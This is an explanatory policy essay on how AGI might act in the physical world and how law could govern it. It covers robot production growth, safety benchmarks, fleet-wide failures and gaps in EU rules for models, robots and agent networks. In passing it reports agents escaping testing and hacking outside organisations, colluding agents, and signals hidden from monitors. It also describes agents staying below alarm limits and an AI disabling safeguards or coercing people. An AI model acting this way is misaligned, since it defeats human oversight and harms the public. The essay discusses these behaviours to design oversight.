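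If $1 million of machinery adds $1 million of value a year and the owners reinvest all of it, their stock of machinery doubles in about a year. Davidson and Hadshar think a one-year doubling time is possible with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, though they expect the first doublings to take a few years.

They then assume that robots get cheaper and faster to make as production grows. They estimate that the earth receives enough sunlight to power about 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times the number built so far, which would take about 30 doublings. The last column below follows from their figures if the first doubling takes a year:

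| Growth in production that makes doubling ten times faster | Doubling time at the end | Time for all 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling never gets faster | 1 year | 30 years |
| 100,000-fold (cautious) | About 6 days | About 7.6 years |
| 1,000-fold (middle) | About 9 hours | Just under 5 years |

In Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive case, the number of robots ends up doubling in less than a second. That isn't credible, which suggests that a trend measured over a small range can't be extended a billionfold. They also warn that factories and infrastructure may not improve as fast as robots do. Their estimate of a doubling time of about a year deserves more weight than their later estimates.

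In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reached a similar figure by another method. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it reinvested everything. He found that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. The agreement lends the estimate some support, but both calculations assume that machines can already do every necessary job.

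### What could slow them down

Critics have raised several bottlenecks:

- **Reinvestment.** Davidson acknowledges that people now reinvest only about 20% of what they produce. At that rate, every doubling would take five times as long, and the cautious case would take about 38 years. Binder expects competition between countries and companies to push the share up. If they reinvested half, he calculates, output would double every 20 months.
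- **Energy.** A solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, so a factory powered by today's panels couldn't copy itself in less than a year. Defenders reply that some plants double in days on sunlight alone. That shows what better technology might achieve, but it doesn't help in the early years.
- **Land and raw materials.** These would become more expensive as robots made labour cheap. Binder answers that mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth.
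- **Jobs that machines can't do.** If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone else could move into those jobs. This works only if they have the right skills and live in the right places.

Chips may be the hardest bottleneck. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory estimates that AGI and capable humanoids would raise annual growth in advanced chip output from the forecast 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%. Output would then double in 4.1 years at best, instead of about 5.3. Lithography machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a test batch of wafers can take months to pass through the factory, however quickly an AI analyses the results.

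The engineer calls the estimate a guess, and it covers only the next two or three years. Binder also expects a slow start, with several years before the economy's total output doubles. The two disagree more about what happens afterwards. The engineer says the most advanced factories are already automated except for maintenance and repair, so robots would do little to speed them up. But the robots would replace some of the last people that AI depends on.

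### Robot production in 2026

Actual production is growing quickly from a very low level, and nobody knows exactly how quickly. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three different counts for the first half of the year, and 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes a fourth from the head of a Chinese industry body:

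| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | More than 40,000 | Chinese makers only |

The Chinese organisations may use a broader definition of a humanoid, or may benefit from reporting a high number. All four counts still exceed the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate for all of 2025.

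Smart Analytics Global counted only 5,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2025, according to An ninh Thủ đô's Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. Shipments have therefore doubled about every six months, faster than Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for self-copying factories. But people still build these robots, and few of the robots do economically useful work. Denain and Rivière attribute most of the demand to research and marketing. Smart Analytics Global expects growth to slow, forecasting 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, a doubling time of about 16 months.

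Parts could also limit production. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into lifting force. Denain and Rivière calculate that the current output of these gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. If robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and might reach 5 to 10 million.

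Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so on these figures the numbers could be there in the early 2030s. The robots would also have to last:

robots in use ≈ robots made each year × years each one works

If factories made 2 million robots a year, the robot workforce would level off at 10 million with robots that lasted five years, but at only 1 million with robots that lasted six months.

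People would probably notice preparations to build humanoid robots in large numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and at least 80,000 people to build and run them. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Governments could use that time to decide how many robots they wanted and who should control them.

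### Testing a robot's judgement

Robots can hurt people long before they can replace them. Engineers have traditionally made robots safe by preventing collisions, but a robot that follows spoken instructions also has to recognize and avoid harmful actions, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone allergic to them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls this semantic safety and introduces Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark to test it.

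The benchmark uses photographs of ordinary homes and offices, edited with AI to add dangers such as a small child or a chainsaw. It also draws on hospital injury reports. For each scene, a model reads an instruction and says whether the instruction is undesirable. The model's score is the percentage of its answers that match people's judgements.

The best score, 84.3%, came from a model given a "constitution", a list of written rules for robots. Constitutions generated from the data worked better than ones written by people. Automatic revision raised the score of one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%. Very short constitutions depend more on the model already being well-intentioned, whereas long, detailed ones held up better when the model had been compromised.

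Suppose a robot misjudges 15.7% of situations as difficult as those in the test, and one in every 1,000 instructions is that difficult. If it gets 200 instructions a day, it will make such a mistake about once a month, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots will make about 31 a day. Some of these mistakes would only be refusals to do something harmless.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave several highly rated language models tasks that a robot might face at home or in a rescue, and every model failed. Models labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "european" or "able-bodied" people. They also accepted instructions to take away someone's mobility aid and to commit sexual predation.

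These models are now old, and the study tested their answers rather than robots in motion. Its advice still applies: if nobody can show that a model is safe for every instruction, its makers should test and approve it only for particular jobs and places. For example, a robot approved for warehouse work doesn't also need approval to handle someone's wheelchair.

Google DeepMind has since released ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of its benchmark. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the new version covers rare injuries better and adds videos and questions about a robot's physical limits. But testing a model's answers can't show whether a robot will act on them, and safeguards trained for text can fail when the model moves a body. For example, a model could correctly answer that a dish is fragile and still grip it too hard.

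### One fault in a thousand robots

The most likely arrangement combines both forms, with one software system steering many machines, which means that many machines can fail at once. The warehouse company from the first section has 1,000 robots running the same model. If robots occasionally dropped boxes because of unrelated faults, workers would deal with a few accidents a day. But an update that made every robot misjudge the weight of a new type of box would cause them all to start dropping it on the same morning.

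Suppose a company sends a faulty update to a fleet of 1,000 robots, each of which lifts 60 boxes an hour, and managers take half an hour to notice the fault. The fleet would make 30,000 faulty lifts in that time. If the company had first tried the update on ten robots, there would have been 300. Gradual updates therefore offer good protection against accidents, though less against an attacker who waits to act until every robot has the compromised software.

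Stopping the fleet can also be dangerous. An office agent can stop mid-sentence without physically hurting anyone, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. Each robot needs a way to put down its load and move into a safe position without help from the central system. It also needs limits on speed and force that the main model can't change. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a separate low-level system for avoiding collisions. These safeguards can stop a robot from crushing a hand, but they can't prevent mistakes that don't involve excessive speed or force, such as serving the wrong food.

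A flaw could spread well beyond one company because a few makers dominate the market. ChinaTechNews reports that AgiBot and Unitree together account for about three-quarters of shipments. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. If one server sent updates to all of these robots, whoever controlled it could reach them all. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots, citing national security and cybersecurity.

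### Robots as soldiers

Armies would obviously use machines that can act without putting soldiers at risk. Binder expects a country with automated industry to outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon, even with a small population. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether an authoritarian government could lose the race to AGI but still be the first to build an automated economy.

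A fault or hack would be far more dangerous in armed robots than in warehouse robots. Rulers have always needed people willing to carry out their orders, and human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Robot soldiers that obeyed one commander would remove this limit on rulers' power.

Armed machines can be built in large numbers before humanoid robots have good hands. Denain and Rivière note that small workshops helped raise wartime drone production to more than 2 million a year. An AI, or a ruler who controlled one, could therefore use armed machines to force people to do work that drones can't, such as repairing a power station, long before machines could replace those people.

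## Rules for AGI of several kinds

The European Union's main law on AI would not cover most of those armed machines, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. For civilian systems, the rules depend on the form the AI takes. Legislators wrote them for models, products and particular uses, so an AGI would fall under whichever rules happened to fit it:

| Form | Main EU rules | What could slip through |
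|---|---|---|
| One large model | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Models still in testing, and abilities added after training |
| Robot | The Machinery Regulation | Bad judgement by AI that doesn't count as a safety component |
| Network of agents from many owners | Separate rules for each model and product | Abilities and harms that arise only in the group |

### Large models

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build on them. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, sound, images or video. The Act treats models that match or exceed the most advanced ones as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission presumes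 that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets that threshold or they expect it to.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists developers' duties under the European AI law. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer also has to test it for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Developers who release a model openly can skip some of the paperwork, but not if it poses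 systemic risk.

The compute threshold is easy to check, but it measures only training. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with a different harness and no extra training. The threshold is also the same whether one copy of a model is running or 11,000.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Learn more about guidelines providers general purpose AI models*).

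The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal questions in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set that covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another that went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

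The attack on Hugging Face raised the harder question of whether the AI Act covers models in testing, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that in October the EU opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models in testing. A Commission official answered that it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

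The official's reading makes practical sense, since outsiders need protection most when containment fails. But it fits the text awkwardly, because an escape is neither a release nor a planned real-world test. Laws against hacking apply either way, but if a court rejected the Commission's view, a developer might be able to run a very capable model internally for a long time before most of the Act's duties applied.

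The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these rules to December 2, 2027. If a company has sold even one copy of a system by then, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. This exemption is generous for software that anyone can copy in minutes.

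New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on large developers, who will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The Act offers a useful second source of information about the biggest models, but like the EU's rules, it is built around a single developer and its own models.

### Robots

A robot maker in Europe also has to follow the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. The regulation covers hazards such as crushing and electric shock, and requires an outside assessment if self-learning software performs a safety function.

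A robot with high-risk AI would originally have had to meet both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery almost entirely under the Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this late change as long contentious. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023 1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*, manufacturers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. In return, the legal guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2, 2028. These will cover areas such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and incident reports.

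For up to 18 months, then, makers of humanoids may have to follow the new machinery law without its AI requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers still have to assess AI risks themselves, using current technical knowledge, until official standards exist.

The AI requirements will apply to a robot's AI only if it is a "safety component" or counts as machinery in its own right. A system that avoids collisions is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent injuries. The model that decides what to cook is a less clear case, because under the European Union's explanation of the new definition, AI meant only for convenience or automation doesn't perform a safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, and a cooking model that ignores a peanut allergy could endanger someone. If regulators apply this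 second part broadly, the law will cover the mistakes of judgement that robot safety tests measure, rather than mostly collisions.

Updates create another gap. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine after sale counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer hadn't foreseen or planned it. A planned update could therefore change how thousands of approved robots behave without triggering a new assessment.

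Technical standards for humanoids are still being written. The International Organization for Standardization has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively balance to stay upright, because cutting the power doesn't make them safe. In early 2026, China published a national framework of standards for humanoids and embodied AI, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. The framework only lists which standards should exist, and each still needs limits that a laboratory can test. Because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, their design choices could become the norm elsewhere.

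For the warehouse company from the first section, the AI Office would oversee the model and national authorities would check the robots. If one flaw in the model caused accidents in ten countries, each authority might at first see only a few faulty machines. Companies that operate robots would need to report failures to the model's developer as well as their own regulator.

### Why rules for single models miss networks

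Suppose ten specialised models each took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Together they would have used five times the threshold for systemic risk, but none would have crossed it. Some might not count as general-purpose either. PPC Land describes guidelines under which a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations. A patchwork AGI made entirely of such specialists could therefore have general abilities without the duties for general-purpose models applying to any of its parts.

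Supervision would be divided too. The AI Office directly supervises an AI system if one company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. National authorities supervise most others. If an agent that a French bank built on an American model worked with one from a German insurer, no single authority would be responsible for what they did together. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and agents can form a group and disband in minutes.

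Tests of one agent at a time also miss harms that come from interaction. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic alignment drift" for the way agents that each behave well alone can start to collude when they interact repeatedly. The language models that kept prices high in simulated markets are an example. Competition law doesn't easily cover such cases, since it mostly forbids agreements between companies and those models never made one.

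Rules for large models would still address part of the problem, because many agents run on a few companies' models. The duty to assess systemic risks could include testing hundreds of copies of a model together before release. Such tests might have revealed how readily OpenAI's agents joined a group attack. They would reveal much less about how the agents would behave among other companies' agents, which the developer may never have seen.

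### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose regulating the environment in which agents interact. Agents would trade services inside a controlled online market, with gates between it and the open internet, banks and power grids. The proposal includes four layers of protection, so that if one fails to stop a problem, another can.

**Market design** sets rules and incentives. For example, an agent might have to deposit a bond before it accepts a risky task, and forfeit the money if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. If the agent could keep its gains even when caught, misconduct would be unprofitable only if:

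bond > gain from misconduct ÷ chance of detection

To deter an agent that could steal $10,000 with a 25% chance of detection, a bond would have to exceed $40,000. Honest agents would have to deposit the same amount, which could exclude small firms. The bond also deters only agents or owners that want to keep the money, and an AI with other aims might accept losing it.

**Baseline agent safety** sets minimum standards that each agent must meet to enter the market. One is that authorised people can reliably stop the agent and any work it has delegated. Suppose an agent gives tasks to three helpers, and each helper gives tasks to three more. Stopping the first agent could leave twelve running, so the market needs a register of who delegated what to whom. If one handover in 20 were missing from the register, a stop order that relied on it would fail to reach about one of the twelve on average.

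**Monitoring and oversight** are meant to catch dangers that the rules weren't designed to prevent. Software would map which agents communicate and raise an alarm if a tight cluster suddenly gained resources or solved much harder problems. The pattern of communication matters more than the volume. The agents on the message board before the Hugging Face attack sent only about 60 messages and files each in less than a week, so an alarm based on how much each agent sent might have missed them. A map would have shown that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents were connected. Overseers should also keep some alarm triggers secret and change them, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit.

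**Regulatory mechanisms**, including insurance, provide authority from outside the market. An agent with a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 million loss would cost about $10,000 a year to insure, before the insurer's costs and profit. If better safeguards cut the chance to 0.2%, insurance would cost about $2,000, so the owner would save money if the safeguards cost less than $8,000 a year. Without such a reward, safer agents could lose customers because safety checks make them slower and more expensive. Insurance works less well if thousands of agents share a flaw, since the claims could all arrive at once and bankrupt the insurer.

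Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the layers are strong together only if they mostly fail for different reasons. If each missed one harmful plan in ten and they failed independently, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But several layers would rely on AI for much of their work, such as watching traffic, judging whether agents had completed their contracts and deciding who loses a bond. If all these systems ran on the same model, one blind spot in it could make several layers fail together.

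They also suggest that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internal reasoning. This is plausible for payments and formal requests but less so for conversation, since agents could hide signals in prices, timing or product descriptions, as Pierucci and colleagues warn.

Their own proposal sets out more of the rules in advance. A "governance graph" would specify who may act, what overseers can observe, which actions carry a penalty and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. It is meant to make obeying the rules each agent's best choice, even if training hasn't given the agent good goals. The approach depends on knowing the agents' goals, because a penalty that deters a profit-seeking agent may not deter one that seeks something else.

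### What the market would cost and who would run it

Restricting agents' access to the outside world makes the market less useful, since agents are valuable because they can pay bills, change software and contact people. But each of these abilities also gives a dangerous group of agents a way out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues consider complete isolation impractical and suggest that people check important actions before they take effect.

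Those checks could be expensive. Suppose the 10,000 office agents from the first section each took 20 important actions a day. A person who spent two minutes on each action could check 240 in an eight-hour day, so the companies would need over 800 reviewers. Agents might also overwhelm or mislead the reviewers. The companies would probably let software approve routine actions and send people only the unusual ones. Safety would then depend on how well the software detects them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with narrow markets that are easier to control.

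Someone also has to run the market. Whoever controlled the register and the stop button could shut out a competitor's agents or ignore misconduct by their own, and a patchwork AGI that gained control could switch off the safeguards. Dividing these powers among several bodies would reduce these risks but could slow an emergency stop. A reasonable compromise might be to let any one body pause a group of agents briefly, but require several to agree before the pause becomes permanent.

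Agents can also operate outside a regulated market, because anyone with enough computing power can run them on a recent open-weight model. The EU's duties for open models apply to the developer, who can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

An official market could still have some power over agents outside it. If banks, cloud providers and large customers dealt only with registered agents, unregistered ones would struggle to earn money legally, much as an unlicensed company does. This would put pressure on businesses that want customers, but it would do little to stop a hidden group that used stolen accounts or needed nothing from the market.

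### Who answers when many agents cause harm

In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, every agent would have a cryptographic identity that other agents couldn't forge, linked to a verified person or company. Any agent created by another agent would be linked to the same owner. Investigators could then trace the seventeen copies in the fictional case of the hacked defence contractor to their owner, even after they had disappeared. But if someone stole the key that proves an agent's identity, the record would identify the wrong owner.

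An agent's identity shows who owned it, but not who caused the harm. Suppose four companies each own one of the agents that produced the financial report in an earlier section. The search agent finds an outdated filing, the second agent extracts its figures correctly, the third analyses them correctly, and the coordinating agent presents the result as current. An investor loses $1 million. Each owner can say that its agent did what the previous one asked, and the investor might be unable to prove that any owner was negligent.

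When employees cause harm together, the victim can usually sue the firm without working out each person's share. Tomašev and colleagues think lawmakers could create something similar for groups of AI agents. Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, owned by people and run by AIs, that could hold property and be sued in its own name.

Both ideas work best for groups that last. A group that exists for three minutes has no assets for a victim to claim, and nobody may know which agents belonged to it. The law could then require the owner of the coordinating agent to pay the victim first, and allow that owner to recover money from the others. That owner would have a reason to hire only agents with insurance and good records. The rule would fail where no agent coordinated the group, so a common fund, financed by small transaction fees, might still be necessary.

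### Governing a few developers or many

Evans and colleagues argue that policies built around a single superintelligent mind may be aimed at preventing a technology that will never exist. They want as much effort to go into building institutions for agents as into building the agents. Their advice is sound for networks of agents, but large models already exist, and one developer could still pull far ahead. Giving up rules for individual developers would mean betting that this won't happen.

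A small number of developers is much easier to supervise. If the EU's 36 evaluators divided their time among six companies, there would be six evaluators for each company, but with 10,000 firms running their own agents, each evaluator would be responsible for nearly 280 firms. Regulators could instead license private auditors and insurers to do the checking, as Tomašev and colleagues suggest. Those auditors would need supervision too, because a firm can shop around for the most lenient one.

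The White House has concentrated on a few companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it depends on companies keeping their word, as do the developers' own pledges to slow down.

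Even if all six did, the accord would cover only part of the problem. It concerns how each company controls itself, not how its agents behave towards other companies' agents. It also leaves out the Chinese companies that make some of the best open-weight models. Nvidia's signature may be useful because almost every large developer buys its chips, but regulating chip sales does more to limit new training than to control agents already running.

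National rules are weak against systems that anyone can copy to another country. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* uses the American name for the dialogue, while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

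The American and Chinese governments don't have to agree on a definition of AGI, or on how many AGIs there will be, to warn each other about an attack. If agents running on a Chinese open model broke into an American power company, a channel for such warnings could help both governments find out whether a state, a criminal or nobody had ordered it. To find out quickly, they would need to trace the agents to an owner, which neither government can yet do reliably.
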